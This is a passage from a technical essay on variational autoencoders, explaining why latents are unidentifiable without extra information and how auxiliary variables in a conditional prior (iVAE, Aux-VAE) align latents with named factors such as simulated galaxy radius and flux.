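# Using observed auxiliary variables to align variational autoencoder latents with known generative factors

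## Variational autoencoders, generative factors and auxiliary variables

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a neural network that compresses each item in a dataset, typically an image, into a short list of numbers, called latent variables or latents, and learns to rebuild the item from them. Engineers use VAEs to generate and compress data. Scientists often also want each latent to represent a property they can identify, such as the size of a galaxy. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this, and a latent may track size, brightness or a blend of the two. Aligning the latents means training the model so that a chosen latent tracks a chosen real property. The usual method is to use information that came with the data, such as a label or a simulator setting.

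### The model and its training objective

Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, describe the VAE as two coupled models, a decoder and an encoder. The decoder is half of a recipe for making data. First draw a code $z$ from a fixed distribution $p(z)$, the prior, which is nearly always a standard Gaussian: every coordinate is independent of the others, with mean 0 and variance 1. Then feed $z$ to the decoder, a network with parameters $\theta$, which returns a distribution over images, $p_\theta(x|z)$. Averaging over all possible codes gives the probability that the whole recipe assigns to an image:

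$$p_\theta(x) = \int p_\theta(x|z)\,p(z)\,dz$$

Training should make this probability high for the real data, but with a neural decoder the integral has no closed form and can't be estimated efficiently. The posterior $p_\theta(z|x)$, the distribution over codes that could have produced a given image, is intractable for the same reason. The VAE therefore adds an encoder, a second network with parameters $\phi$, which takes an image and outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a variance $\sigma_j^2$ for each latent $j$. These define the approximate posterior $q_\phi(z|x)$, a Gaussian with uncorrelated coordinates. Because all images share one encoder, the VAE doesn't need a separate optimization for each image.

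For any encoder whatsoever, the following holds exactly:

$$\log p_\theta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z|x)}\left[\log p_\theta(x,z) - \log q_\phi(z|x)\right] + \mathrm{KL}\left(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(z|x)\right)$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another; it is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are equal. The first term on the right therefore never exceeds $\log p_\theta(x)$, and this is why it bears the name evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Unlike the integral, it is something a computer can estimate. A more readable form is

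$$\mathrm{ELBO}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z|x)}\left[\log p_\theta(x|z)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

The first term measures reconstruction quality by how probable the decoder makes the original image, given a code drawn from the encoder's output for that image. The second penalizes the encoder's output for diverging from the prior. With a standard Gaussian prior, the penalty is $\frac{1}{2}\sum_j(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log\sigma_j^2)$, which is zero if the encoder ignores the image and returns mean 0 and variance 1 for every latent. A latent that carries information about the image increases this penalty, so training keeps the latent informative only if reconstruction improves by more than the penalty increases.

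Kingma and Welling point out that raising the ELBO (approximately) improves the fit to the data and also brings the encoder's output closer to the true posterior. The reparameterization trick allows gradient-based training despite the random sampling of $z$. The program draws standard Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ and sets $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, so derivatives can flow through $\mu$ and $\sigma$ while the randomness comes only from $\epsilon$.

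One more distribution matters for everything that follows. The aggregate posterior is the encoder's output averaged over the data, $q(z) = \int q_\phi(z|x)\,p(x)\,dx$. It is the cloud of codes that results from encoding the whole dataset. (Papers also write "aggregated posterior" or "expected variational posterior".) Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, use it to split the ELBO's second term, averaged over the data, into two parts:

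$$\mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\left[\mathrm{KL}(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))\right] = I(x;z) + \mathrm{KL}(q(z)\,\|\,p(z))$$

Here $I(x;z)$ is the mutual information between images and codes, or how much a code reveals about which image it came from. The other part is the mismatch between the cloud and the prior. Any correlation between two latents across a dataset appears in this cloud, not in the encoder's output for a single image, whose coordinates are uncorrelated by construction.

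Most people take the encoder's mean $\mu(x)$ as the value of the latents for an image, but the means are distributed differently from the sampled codes. Locatello and colleagues found that most of the methods they tested produced sampled codes with uncorrelated coordinates, but the coordinates of the means stayed correlated, and often became more correlated as the penalties grew stronger.

### Simulated galaxies and three benchmark datasets

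A concrete dataset helps here. Ganguli, Ramachandra and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretability in Generative Modeling*, the paper that introduced a model called Aux-VAE, made 16,384 greyscale pictures of galaxies with GalSim, a simulator that telescope projects use widely. Each picture is 33 by 33 pixels with one galaxy at the centre, and five numbers determine it:

| Factor | What it sets | Range |
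|---|---|---|
| flux | apparent brightness, in counts | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| radius | size on the sky, in arcseconds | 0.1 to 1 |
| g1, g2 | two components of gravitational shear, the stretching of the galaxy's image by the gravity of matter in front of it | −0.5 to 0.5 each |
| psf | width of the point-spread function, the blur that the instrument adds | 0.2 to 0.4 |

These are generative factors, meaning real properties of the observed object (or, for psf, of the instrument) that help determine the data. The 1,089 pixel values depend on five numbers, so a VAE with ten latents, the size Ganguli and colleagues trained, has more than enough to represent them all. Ideally, changing one latent would make the galaxy larger without changing its brightness or shape.

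The simulation makes the model's task easier in some respects. Every galaxy is an exponential disk, a light profile that suits the outer parts of spiral galaxies, whereas real galaxies also include ellipticals, barred spirals and irregulars. Latin hypercube sampling spreads the points evenly over each factor's range and introduces no link between factors. The factors also differ a lot in how much they matter. When Ganguli and colleagues laid the images out on a two-dimensional similarity map, galaxies with similar psf values did not group together at all, so a VAE has little to gain from encoding psf in a latent.

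Three older image collections serve as standard tests. dSprites, from Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017), has 737,280 black-and-white images of a square, ellipse or heart, one for every combination of shape, scale, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position. Cars3D comes from the car renderings in *Deep Visual Analogy-Making* (Reed, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). *Measuring Orthogonality in Representations of Generative Models* (2024) describes it as 17,568 colour images of 183 car models, seen from 24 rotation angles and 4 camera elevations. Shapes3D, which Burgess and Kim (2018) released as the *3D Shapes Dataset*, has 480,000 colour images of a solid object in a room, covering every combination of floor, wall and object colour, scale, shape and orientation. Because each collection includes every combination of its factors, the factors are independent of one another, which is seldom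 true in real measurements.

### Why the latents have no names

Suppose training on the galaxies went perfectly, and latent 1 tracks radius while latent 2 tracks flux. Now rotate the latent space by 45 degrees, so that

$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Rotating a standard Gaussian leaves it unchanged, so the new codes $z'$ have exactly the same distribution as the old ones. If a new decoder undoes the rotation and then applies the old decoder, the new model assigns every possible image the same probability as before, so images alone cannot distinguish the two models. But a high value of $z_2'$ now means "large and bright", and a high value of $z_1'$ means "large and faint", so making a galaxy bigger changes both latents.

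Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, make this argument and then prove a more general version: the same trouble arises with any prior that is the same for every data point. (Their remedy is a conditional prior, one that changes with an extra observed variable.)

Training maximizes the ELBO rather than the probability of the data itself, so it can favor some latent axes over others. Rotating the latents leaves the ELBO unchanged only if the encoder's output rotates too, and a rotated Gaussian generally has correlated coordinates, which the standard encoder cannot output. The resulting preference comes from a simplification chosen for convenience in the encoder's design, not from any information about factors such as radius or flux. Swapping two latents or flipping the sign of either still leaves the ELBO unchanged. Even if a VAE separated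 the factors cleanly, its user would have to find out which latent was radius and whether higher values meant a larger radius.

A second hope is that the trick depends on the Gaussian's perfect roundness. The galaxy factors are spread evenly over their ranges, like points in a box, and a rotated box is a different box. Locatello and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the 2019 International Conference on Machine Learning, closed off this route. They studied unsupervised disentanglement, the attempt to get each latent to capture a single factor by training on the data alone, with no labels. Their theorem covers any $z$ with two or more independent coordinates and a density. For every such $z$ there are infinitely many one-to-one maps $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, while every coordinate of $f(z)$ depends on every coordinate of $z$:

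$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i, j, \text{ almost everywhere}$$

In this formula, $u$ is just a point in latent space. The proof constructs $f$ explicitly by converting the latents to Gaussians and then using the rotation argument. It first passes each coordinate through its own cumulative distribution function, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1, and then through the inverse of the Gaussian's cumulative function, which makes it a standard Gaussian. Next, it multiplies the resulting vector by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) with no zero entries. Finally, it reverses the first two steps. The result has the same distribution as the original latents, but each new coordinate depends on all the old ones.

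Therefore, if a method finds latents that match the true factors perfectly, there is another set of factors, $f(z)$, that would have produced the same images but is completely entangled in those latents. The method has only the images, so it cannot determine which set is real. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that this holds even with infinitely many samples. The theorem assumes independent factors, although *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) predicts a similar result without that assumption. The theorem also concerns arbitrary data, whereas real data may have structure that steers a particular model towards the right factors. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens.

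The standard unsupervised baseline is β-VAE (Higgins et al., 2017), which multiplies the divergence term of the ELBO by a constant β, usually greater than 1. A larger β reduces the information that codes carry about images and pushes the aggregate posterior towards the prior, in the hope that independent latents will represent separate factors.

Locatello and colleagues tested β-VAE and five other unsupervised methods on seven datasets, with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds for each, training more than 12,000 models. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Two runs with identical settings could therefore get quite different scores, which is roughly what one would expect if the objective doesn't determine a unique solution. They also found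 no way to pick out the good runs without labels. Neither the ELBO nor reconstruction error reliably tracked the scores. When the same disentanglement score was used on both datasets, settings that did well on one matched or beat a random choice on the other only 59.3% of the time.

These experiments used mostly synthetic images and a single network architecture, so they don't rule out a better-designed unsupervised method. But the generative factors in their data were independent, as these methods' penalties assume, and I don't expect messier data to be easier.

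### Two meanings of "auxiliary variable"

If images alone cannot determine which factor each latent represents, other information is needed. An auxiliary variable, written $u$, is an observed label or measurement that the modeller takes to indicate a generative factor. Each data point $x$ is paired with one, so the dataset consists of pairs $(x, u)$. The variable can be a class label, such as "heart" for a dSprites image, or a simulation input, such as a galaxy's radius, which is known because GalSim needs it to draw the galaxy. It can also be a summary statistic, such as the total light summed over an image's pixels as an estimate of flux. Khemakhem and colleagues also allow a time index or the previous points in a time series. A time index doesn't measure a particular factor, but it can still carry information about how the factors are distributed at that moment.

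The auxiliary variable $u$ is distinct from the generative factor, even when the two have the same value, as they do in a simulation. For a galaxy observed through a telescope, the factor is the galaxy's actual radius, while $u$ is an astronomer's estimate of that radius from a blurred, noisy image and may be wrong.

Ganguli and colleagues assume that the auxiliary variables cover only some of the factors, and they divide the latents to match. Training ties each guided latent, in $z_{aux}$, to one auxiliary variable, while the residual latents, $z_{rec}$, can encode the remaining information. For the galaxies, they tried three sets of auxiliary variables: all five factors, only radius and the two shears, and only flux and psf. They rescaled every factor to run from 0 to 1, treating discrete factors as if they had an order. This is harmless for radius but arbitrary for car identity in Cars3D,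 since nothing makes car model 90 lie between models 89 and 91.

Other VAE papers use the same phrase for something unobserved. Maaløe, Sønderby and colleagues (2016), in *Auxiliary Deep Generative Models*, add extra latent variables $a$ to make the encoder more flexible. A standard encoder outputs a plain Gaussian with uncorrelated coordinates, which fits badly when the true posterior has, say, two separate peaks. In their model the encoder first draws $a$ and then draws $z$ given $a$, so that

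$$q(z|x) = \int q(z|a,x)\,q(a|x)\,da$$

This mixture of many simple Gaussians can have several peaks and correlated coordinates. They define $p(x,z,a) = p(a|x,z)\,p(x,z)$, and integrating over $a$ gives back the original model, so $z$ still generates $x$ in the same way. The dataset contains no values of $a$, so $a$ cannot be used to identify which latent is radius. They also train on labelled images, where the counterpart of $u$ is the class label, $y$.

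## What it means for a latent to be aligned with a named factor

When every galaxy has a radius label, one can ask whether a particular latent tracks radius, but "tracks" could mean several things. The latent might equal the radius, rise with it along a curve, or follow it closely while also responding to flux. It might also give the right radius for real images even though increasing it doesn't make a generated galaxy bigger. Several groups have stated exact conditions for alignment, but they disagree about which of these cases count as success.

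### The three Aux-VAE conditions

Ganguli and colleagues impose three conditions on the guided latents $z_{aux}$ and the residual latents $z_{rec}$:

1. Explicitness: $\mathbb{E}[z_{aux,j}\,|\,u] = u_j$. Among galaxies with the same label, guided latent $j$ averages to the label itself.
2. Intra-independence: $u_j \perp z_{aux,j'}$ whenever $j \neq j'$. The latent for radius carries no information about the shear labels.
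3. Inter-independence: $u \perp z_{rec}$. The residual latents carry no information about any label.

They state these as properties of the prior, which training should reproduce in the aggregate posterior. Fixing only the average would allow a very noisy latent, so the prior also gives each guided latent a variance of only $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training pairs. As $n$ grows, the correlation between label and latent under the prior approaches 1. Explicitness and intra-independence can both hold only if the auxiliary variables are uncorrelated, as they are in the galaxy simulation.

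Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026), in *Disentangled Deep Priors for Bayesian Inverse Problems*, restate the conditions as correlations between the labels and the encoder's means: near ±1 for each matched pair and near 0 for all others. This version is looser because it accepts a latent that decreases as its factor increases, or one on a different scale. They also point out that zero correlation between individual pairs is weaker than independence. For example, a residual latent could equal +1 when the two shears have the same sign and −1 when they don't. Neither shear alone helps to predict this latent, so it passes every pairwise check, even though the two shears together determine it.

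### Consistency and restrictiveness

All of these conditions relate labels to codes, without involving the images that the decoder produces. *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) starts from the generated images instead. It assumes an oracle encoder $e^*$ that returns the true factors of any image. Let $g$ be the decoder, $I$ a set of indices, and $\setminus I$ all the other indices.

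To test consistency, draw $z_I$ from the prior, then draw the remaining latents twice, independently, given that $z_I$. Call the two draws $z_{\setminus I}$ and $z'_{\setminus I}$. The latents $z_I$ are consistent with the factors $s_I$ if

$$\mathbb{E}\,\| e^*_I(g(z_I, z_{\setminus I})) - e^*_I(g(z_I, z'_{\setminus I})) \|^2 = 0$$

In other words, hold the radius latent still and redraw the others, and the measured radius must not move. Restrictiveness swaps the roles. Draw $z_{\setminus I}$ once, then draw $z_I$ twice given it, and require

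$$\mathbb{E}\,\| e^*_{\setminus I}(g(z_I, z_{\setminus I})) - e^*_{\setminus I}(g(z'_I, z_{\setminus I})) \|^2 = 0$$

Now only the radius latent changes, and everything except the radius must stay the same. Shu and colleagues say that $z_I$ disentangles $s_I$ if it meets both conditions. The repeated draws are conditional, so the definitions still make sense when factors depend on one another.

Consistency and restrictiveness don't imply each other. Suppose a decoder with two latents draws a galaxy with flux $z_2$ and radius $z_1 - z_2$. Changing $z_1$ alone changes only the radius, so $z_1$ is restricted to radius. But it isn't consistent with radius, because redrawing $z_2$ changes the radius even when $z_1$ is fixed. $z_2$ is consistent with flux, because it determines the flux regardless of $z_1$, but it isn't restricted to flux, because changing it also changes the radius. Shu and colleagues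 found both patterns in models trained on the Shapes3D images. In one model, a latent determined the object's colour but also changed its shape. In another, a latent changed only the colour, but which colour it gave depended on the other latents.

The verdicts on $z_1$ and $z_2$ mirror each other for a reason. Writing $C$ for consistency and $R$ for restrictiveness,

$$C(I) \Leftrightarrow R(\setminus I)$$

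Both sides describe the same experiment: hold $z_I$, redraw everything else, and check whether $s_I$ moved. Shu and colleagues build a small calculus around this rule. If a property holds for two sets of indices, it also holds for their union and their intersection, so consistency for factors {1, 2} and for {2, 3} gives consistency for factor 2 alone. (Some of these rules need a latent space without awkward gaps: it must be possible to get from any allowed code to any other by changing one group of latents at a time.)

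If every latent is consistent with its own factor, every latent is also restricted to it. For example, the union of all factors other than radius is consistent, so by the rule above the radius latent is restricted to radius. This argument requires consistency for every factor. If the labels cover only radius and the two shears, consistency for all three ensures that changing the radius latent does not change the shears, but it may still change the flux.

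Both properties also have encoder versions, which replace the learned decoder with the true process that generates the images. For example, if two images are rendered with the same true radius but with the other factors redrawn, the encoder's radius latent must take the same value for both. These versions are easy to test on simulated data because the simulator can render the images. They don't require knowing the radius, only that the two images share it.

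### Modularity, compactness and the other "explicitness"

An older vocabulary describes the code as a whole. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, distinguish three properties:

- Modularity: each latent carries information about at most one factor.
- Compactness: each factor appears in only one latent, or a few.
- Explicitness: a simple mapping, such as a linear one, takes the code to the factor's value.

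None of the three depends on which latent encodes which factor. Swapping the latents for radius and flux preserves all three but violates the Aux-VAE conditions. When the factors are independent, the encoder version of consistency amounts to modularity with a fixed pairing of latents and factors, so latent $j$ depends only on factor $j$. Restrictiveness has no such counterpart. In the two-latent example, $z_1$ is restricted to radius but isn't modular, because it equals radius plus flux.

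Ridgeway and Mozer consider modularity and explicitness essential, but not compactness. They use orientation as a counterexample. An object at 359 degrees looks almost the same as one at 1 degree, but the two numbers are far apart. Encoding the angle as its sine and cosine keeps similar pictures close together but requires two latents instead of one. They also worry that forcing a network to find a minimal code could trap training in poor solutions. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* equates disentanglement with modularity alone.

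The word "explicitness" therefore has two meanings. In Aux-VAE, it means that one particular latent matches one particular label. For Ridgeway and Mozer, it means that some simple readout of the entire code recovers the factor. Consider again a perfect code for radius and flux, rotated by 45 degrees. Adding the two rotated latents and dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives back the radius exactly, so the code is explicit in Ridgeway and Mozer's sense. But neither latent alone is the radius, so the code fails Aux-VAE's condition. Ridgeway and Mozer rank readouts by simplicity, and they count a cut-off on a single latent as simpler than a linear combination of all the latents. Aux-VAE in effect requires a single-latent readout and specifies which latent to read.

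Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), in *GlanceNets*, take a position between the two. They wanted classifiers whose internal concepts people can understand, and they call a latent aligned with a factor if fixing the factor fixes the latent, regardless of the other factors, and the latent always rises or always falls as the factor increases. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) also defines alignment by these two requirements.

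### Five hard cases

The differences are easiest to see in codes that are nearly right. Suppose the five galaxy factors are independent and have exact labels, radius $r$ and flux $f$ are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and training has assigned $z_1$ to radius and $z_2$ to flux.

- Cube: $z_1 = r^3$, and everything else is perfect.
- Copy: $z_1 = r$, but a residual latent also equals $r$.
- Sum: $z_1 = r + f$, while $z_2 = f$.
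- Spread: ten uncorrelated latents each hold an equal share of $r$. A linear probe, meaning a small model trained to predict a factor from the latents, recovers $r$ exactly from all ten. The best single latent explains only 10% of its variance.
- Bypass: a conditional VAE passes $u$ straight to the decoder along with $z$. The latents have nothing left to encode, and the encoder returns the same code for every image.

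The table gives the encoder versions of consistency and restrictiveness, for $z_1$ and radius.

| Condition | Cube | Copy | Sum | Spread | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitness (Aux-VAE) | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Guided latents independent of other labels | yes | yes | no | no | trivially |
| Residual latents independent of all labels | yes | no | yes | no | trivially |
| Consistency | yes | yes | no | no | trivially |
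| Restrictiveness | yes | no | yes | no | trivially |
| Modularity | yes | yes | no | no | trivially |
| Compactness | yes | no | radius yes, flux no | no | trivially |
| Explicitness (Ridgeway and Mozer) | nearly | yes | yes | yes | no |

The cube is the mildest failure. A galaxy of radius 0.5 gets a latent value of 0.125, which violates the Aux-VAE condition, but the latent's correlation with radius is still 0.92, and anyone who knows the curve can invert it. The cube also satisfies Marconato and colleagues' definition, and the shape of the curve doesn't affect consistency or restrictiveness. Squaring a shear component would be worse, because galaxies stretched in opposite directions would get the same code. The encoder version of consistency would still hold, since the shear determines the latent, but no readout could recover the sign of the shear component.

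Marconato and colleagues also accept copies, arguing that a latent keeps its meaning even if another latent repeats it. That is reasonable for someone who only reads the code, but copies cause problems for someone who edits it. Turning up $z_1$ alone gives the decoder a contradictory code, in which one latent indicates a large galaxy and the other a small one. No such code occurred in training, so whether the galaxy grows depends on which copy the decoder uses.

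When $z_1$ is the sum of radius and flux, its correlation with each is 0.71. Intra-independence detects the problem only because flux has a label. In the version of the galaxy experiment with labels for just radius and shear, only explicitness could reveal flux leaking into the radius latent, and correlation detects small leaks poorly. If $z_1 = r + 0.1f$, the correlation with radius is still 0.995.

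The spread case fully separates the two kinds of explicitness. It also fails modularity, because radius occupies all ten latents, so any other factor has to share a latent with it. A successful probe is good evidence that the code contains the information, but no evidence that a particular latent is aligned.

The bypass is the oddest case because a code with no information meets every requirement except the two kinds of explicitness. Shu and colleagues rule out such empty codes by requiring a decoder that reproduces the distribution of real images from the latents alone, so the latents must hold every factor. Aux-VAE guards against the bypass by giving its decoder $z$ but not $u$, so any information about radius has to pass through the latents. The user of a conditional VAE can still choose a generated galaxy's radius by setting $u$, as long as the decoder uses it, but the model's latents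 contain no estimate of the radius for a new image with no label.

### Reading a factor and controlling it

An astronomer would use the encoder to measure the radius of a newly photographed galaxy, and the decoder to see the same galaxy at twice the size. If the decoder exactly inverted the encoder, accurate measurement would guarantee at least that setting the radius latent to 0.7 produced a galaxy of radius 0.7. *Embrace the Gap* (2022) proves that this inversion holds in an idealized limit. As the noise in the decoder's output shrinks to zero, the mean of the best possible encoder approaches the inverse of the decoder, and the encoder's variance approaches zero.

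*The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* (Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues, 2020) showed that a normally trained VAE encoder need not map the decoder's own samples back to the latents that produced them. Training constrains the encoder only on a finite set of real images, so its output on other images can be almost anything. In one experiment, repeatedly encoding and decoding an image of a coloured digit made the image drift. A latent may therefore give the correct radius for every real galaxy, while an unusual combination of latents decodes to a galaxy of the wrong size. The paper's remedy adds the decoder's samples to training, with a term that rewards the encoder for recovering their latents.

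Ganguli and Constantinescu acknowledge that the Aux-VAE penalties act on the encoder and don't directly control the decoder's sensitivities. As a separate check, they propose nudging the guided latents, then the residual latents, and comparing the directions in which the output moves. The overlap is 0 if the directions are perpendicular and 1 if the two groups share a direction. For Aux-VAEs trained on two heat-flow problems, a related normalized measure was 0.139 and 0.086, which they call moderate. Such numbers are hard to interpret because even perfectly separated factors can overlap in pixel space. For example, making a galaxy brighter and making it larger both brighten its outskirts.

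The usual plots also test different properties. A scatterplot of encoded latents against true factors shows how well a factor can be read from a latent. A traversal, which encodes one image, varies a single latent and decodes the results, shows how well the latent controls the factor. Ganguli and colleagues found that the scatterplots for IDVAE, an earlier model that also uses auxiliary variables, looked entangled, but in traversals three of its latents lined up well with radius and the two shears. The sum case would produce the same pattern, with a smeared scatterplot for $z_1$ and a traversal in which only the radius changes. A traversal from a single starting image can show restrictiveness, but testing consistency requires setting the latent to the same values for several starting images and checking whether the same value always gives the same radius.

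## Putting the auxiliary variable into the prior

A standard Gaussian prior is unchanged by rotation, so a VAE can rotate its latents without fitting the images any worse. Labels can remove this freedom. The earliest approach made the label one of the latents. More recent models keep the label out of the latents and make the prior depend on it, so a galaxy with a radius label of 0.7 has a different prior from one with a label of 0.2.

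### Labels used directly as latents

Kingma, Mohamed and colleagues (2014), in *Semi-Supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models*, wanted to learn from many images of which only a few had labels. Their decoder draws an image from a class label $u$ and a code $z$ together. If an image comes with a label, training plugs it in. Otherwise the label is one more unknown, and a classifier $q(u|x)$ supplies probabilities for it. If $\mathcal{L}(x,u)$ is the ELBO of a labelled image, an unlabelled image contributes

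$$\mathcal{U}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(u|x)}[\mathcal{L}(x,u)] + H(q(u|x))$$

The first term averages the labelled ELBO over the classifier's guesses. The second, the entropy of those guesses, favors spreading the probability over several labels unless the images strongly support one. Neither formula trains the classifier on labelled images, so the objective also includes an ordinary classification loss.

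Siddharth, Paige and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Disentangled Representations with Semi-Supervised Deep Generative Models*, extended this from a single class label to any set of named variables, with dependencies among them, that the modeller specifies. Ordinary latents represent everything else.

This design guarantees alignment because the radius label is itself the latent coordinate for radius. But $z$ may also encode the radius, in which case changing the label won't reliably change the radius of the decoded galaxy. The decoder also treats each label as exact, so if an astronomer's estimate of a radius is 10% too high, the decoder learns to draw that galaxy from the wrong value. *An Identifiable Double VAE For Disentangled Representations* (Mita, Filippone and Michiardi, 2020) contrasts such methods, which make the auxiliary variable part of the latent space, with those that use it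 only to structure that space.

### The ELBO with a conditional prior

Suppose the recipe for an image starts from its label. First draw a code from a conditional prior $p(z|u)$, then decode it. The decoder receives $z$ but not $u$, so the label can affect the image only through the code. The probability of an image given its label is then

$$p_\theta(x|u) = \int p_\theta(x|z)\,p(z|u)\,dz$$

This integral is as intractable as the earlier one, and the same trick works. Multiply and divide by any distribution $q(z)$ over codes, and use the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality):

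$$\log p_\theta(x|u) = \log \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\frac{p_\theta(x|z)\,p(z|u)}{q(z)}\right] \geq \mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p_\theta(x|z)] - \mathrm{KL}(q(z)\,\|\,p(z|u))$$

The right-hand side is the usual ELBO with $p(z|u)$ in place of $p(z)$. The gap between it and $\log p_\theta(x|u)$ is $\mathrm{KL}(q(z)\,\|\,p_\theta(z|x,u))$, which measures how far $q$ is from the true posterior given the image and the label.

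The derivation allows the encoder to take either the image alone, $q(z|x)$, or the image and the label, $q(z|x,u)$. Only the second can close the gap completely, because the true posterior depends on both. Kim, Liu and Wei (2022), in *Covariate-informed Representation Learning to Prevent Posterior Collapse of iVAE*, prove that an image-only encoder always leaves some gap if the prior varies with $u$. The gap is small when the label can be inferred almost exactly from the image, as with a galaxy's radius in a sharp picture.

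### A learned prior and a fixed one

The identifiable VAE, or iVAE, of Khemakhem and colleagues has a learned prior and an encoder that takes both $x$ and $u$. Given $u$, the latents are independent, and each follows a distribution from the exponential family, a broad class that includes the Gaussian:

$$\log p(z|u) = \sum_i \Big( b_i(z_i) + w_i(u) \cdot t_i(z_i) \Big) - c(u)$$

Here $t_i(z_i)$ is a short list of functions of latent $i$, called its sufficient statistics, and $w_i(u)$ is a matching list of weights that change with the label. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The function $b_i$ doesn't depend on the label, and $c(u)$ makes the total probability equal to 1. For a Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $v$, the statistics are $z$ and $z^2$, with weights $m/v$ and $-1/(2v)$. In practice iVAEs use Gaussians, so the formula amounts to a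 mean and a variance for each latent, both functions of $u$. A lookup table can store these functions if $u$ takes only a few values. More often, a neural network trained together with the encoder and decoder computes them.

Aux-VAE leaves nothing in the prior to learn. With $d$ auxiliary variables, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, Ganguli and colleagues set

$$p(z|u) = \prod_{j=1}^{d} \mathcal{N}(z_j;\, u_j, \tau^2) \prod_{j=d+1}^{d_z} \mathcal{N}(z_j;\, 0, 1)$$

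where $\tau^2$ is a small variance and $d_z$ is the number of latents. The first product covers the guided latents and the second the residual latents. The encoder takes only the image.

| | iVAE | Aux-VAE |
|---|---|---|
| Prior mean of a latent | learned function of all of $u$ | $u_j$ for guided latent $j$, 0 for residual latents |
| Prior variance of a latent | learned function of all of $u$ | $\tau^2$ if guided, 1 if residual |
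| Encoder input | image and label | image |
| What $u$ can be | anything informative about the factors, such as a time index | one number for each named factor |
| Which latent goes with which factor | unknown until someone checks | fixed in advance |

The iVAE is more flexible than Aux-VAE. The time of a measurement may help an iVAE separate factors that nobody has labelled, whereas Aux-VAE would just assign one latent to the time. But nothing in an iVAE ties the first latent to the first auxiliary variable.

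### The cost of missing a label

The divergence term shows how strongly the Aux-VAE prior holds a guided latent in place. If the encoder returns mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ for that latent, then

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\log\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2} - 1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2} + \frac{(\mu - u)^2}{\tau^2}\right]$$

When the encoder's variance equals the prior's, the first three terms cancel and leave

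$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{(\mu-u)^2}{2\tau^2}$$

This is a squared error, so the guided part of the divergence works like a regression of the label on the image, with weight $1/(2\tau^2)$. The table gives the penalty in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits, when the latent differs from the label by 0.1, a tenth of the label's range. The last column is the correlation between label and latent under the prior, for a label spread evenly from 0 to 1.

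| Prior variance $\tau^2$ | Standard deviation | Cost of missing by 0.1 | Correlation under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.005 nats | 0.28 |
| 1/64 | 0.125 | 0.32 nats | 0.92 |
| 1/128 | 0.088 | 0.64 nats | 0.96 |
| 1/16,384 | 0.008 | 82 nats | 0.9996 |

A variance of 1 would tie the latent only loosely to its label, because even the priors for the smallest and largest galaxies would share about 62% of their probability. The other rows use values from the papers. The last row applies the $1/n$ rule of Ganguli and colleagues to the full set of 16,384 galaxies. But Ganguli, Kéruzoré and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Physical Drivers of Dark Matter Halo Structures with Auxiliary-Variable-Guided Generative Models*, generally use the inverse of the batch size, the number of images processed at once in training, which was 64 for the galaxies and 128 for the halos.

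The two rules give very different models. Under the first, the penalty for a miss of 0.1 is 256 times as large as it would be with the galaxy batch size, and doubling the dataset doubles the penalty on every image. The second ties the penalty to the batch size, which people usually choose to suit their hardware. Neither rule depends on how accurate the labels are. The multiplier β on the whole divergence term also scales the penalty. It was 5 for the galaxies, which raises the 0.32 nats to 1.6.

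The same formula shows how a fixed prior deals with rotation. Suppose two guided latents exactly equal radius and flux, and are then rotated by 45 degrees. Under a standard Gaussian prior, the rotation doesn't change the loss. Under the Aux-VAE prior with variance 1/64, it adds 12.5 nats per galaxy on average, if radius and flux are independent and evenly spread. Swapping the two latents adds 10.7 nats. A learned prior can rotate or swap along with the latents. If only the prior means depend on $u$, and the variances are all equal, rotating an iVAE's latents doesn't increase its loss. This is one reason the iVAE theorems need the prior to vary with $u$ in richer ways.

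The encoder's variance $\sigma^2$ for a guided latent doesn't estimate the uncertainty in the label, so it can't be used as an error bar. The divergence is smallest when $\sigma^2 = \tau^2$, regardless of how well the image determines the label. Suppose a galaxy is so blurred that its radius could be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. The divergence pulls the latent's mean towards the average radius of galaxies that look like it, about 0.5, but still pulls its variance towards $\tau^2$.

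### Images without labels

The two designs differ most when a new image has no label. Aux-VAE needs $u$ only to compute the training loss, so an astronomer can later run the encoder on an unlabelled galaxy image and read the radius from the first latent.

An iVAE's standard encoder can't run without $u$, and there are several ways around this. One is to train a separate network that predicts $u$ from $x$ and to feed its prediction to the encoder. Any error in the prediction then carries over to the latents. Another is to average over the labels that the image might have had:

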